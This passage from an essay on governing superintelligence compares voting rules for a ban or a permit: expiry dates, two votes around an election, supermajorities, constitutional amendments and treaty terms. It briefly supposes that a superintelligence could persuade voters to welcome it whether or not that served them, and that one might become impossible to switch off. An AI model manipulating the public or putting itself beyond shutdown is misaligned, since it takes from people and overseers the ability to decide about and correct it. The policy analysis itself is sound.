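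Later public opinion is an imperfect test of today's decision, because the decision helps to shape that opinion, as may have happened with nuclear power in France. Superintelligence would be better than people at persuasion, so it could persuade voters to welcome it whether or not it had been good for them. A ban can also distort opinion, because people don't miss cures that it prevented anyone from discovering. Asking what voters in twenty years would want is therefore useful only if one imagines them well informed about what would have happened both with a ban and without one.

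### Voting rules for lasting decisions

Legislatures already have ways to protect later voters from a hasty decision, but each works differently for a ban on superintelligence than for permission to build it.

| Rule | Effect on a ban | Effect on permission to build |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Development resumes unless legislators renew the ban | Development stops unless legislators renew the permission |
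| Two votes with an election between them | Companies can continue until the second vote | A brief wave of enthusiasm isn't enough |
| Two-thirds majority | 60% of voters can't get a ban | 60% of voters can't get permission |
| Constitutional amendment | Later voters have great difficulty lifting the ban | Authority is clear, but the risk remains |

An expiry date is closest to what Jefferson wanted. People who think building superintelligence too soon is the worse mistake should put the expiry date on the permit, so that development stops if legislators do nothing. The permit has to expire before the irreversible step, because its expiry would not stop a system that nobody can switch off.

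Requiring more than one vote makes it less likely that a temporary mood will decide the outcome. Sweden's parliament amends the constitution by voting twice, with a general election in between. If a passing scare or craze had a 30% chance of producing a majority at any one vote, and the two votes were independent, it would have only a 9% chance of winning both. This process is slow, so a country considering a ban would need a moratorium between the votes, or companies might finish building the technology before the second one.

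A supermajority rule, such as two thirds, makes existing law harder to change. Madison allowed that a society might require more than a simple majority, and it has good reason to when one mistake would be worse than the other. If wrongly building something is k times as bad as wrongly refusing it, a society should build only when the probability that building is right exceeds k/(k + 1), which is two thirds if k is 2 and 90% if k is 9. A share of the vote isn't a probability of being right, so the formula can't determine how large a majority to require, but it does support requiring more agreement before the more dangerous step.

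Requiring a two-thirds vote both to ban superintelligence and to authorize it would currently favor the companies, because building it is already legal. The 58% of registered voters who opposed it in Bryson Gillette's survey would be enough for a ban under majority rule but not under a two-thirds rule. It would make more sense to let a simple majority forbid superintelligence and to require two thirds to authorize it. Just over a third of voters could then deny everyone else its benefits, which is a serious drawback, though they would have to maintain that share every time the question came up.

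Amending the US Constitution takes two thirds of both chambers of Congress and three quarters of the states, so 13 states can block an amendment. Passing one may also be too slow. The Eighteenth Amendment, ratified in 1919, banned making and selling alcohol, and another amendment repealed it in 1933. Even a constitutional ban can thus be reversed, but 14 years is a long time to keep a mistaken policy.

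American voting rules don't bind other countries, but a treaty can use some of the same methods. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 with a 25-year term, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. A treaty on superintelligence could start with a much shorter term, perhaps five years, provided its members decided in advance whether development could resume if they failed to agree on an extension.
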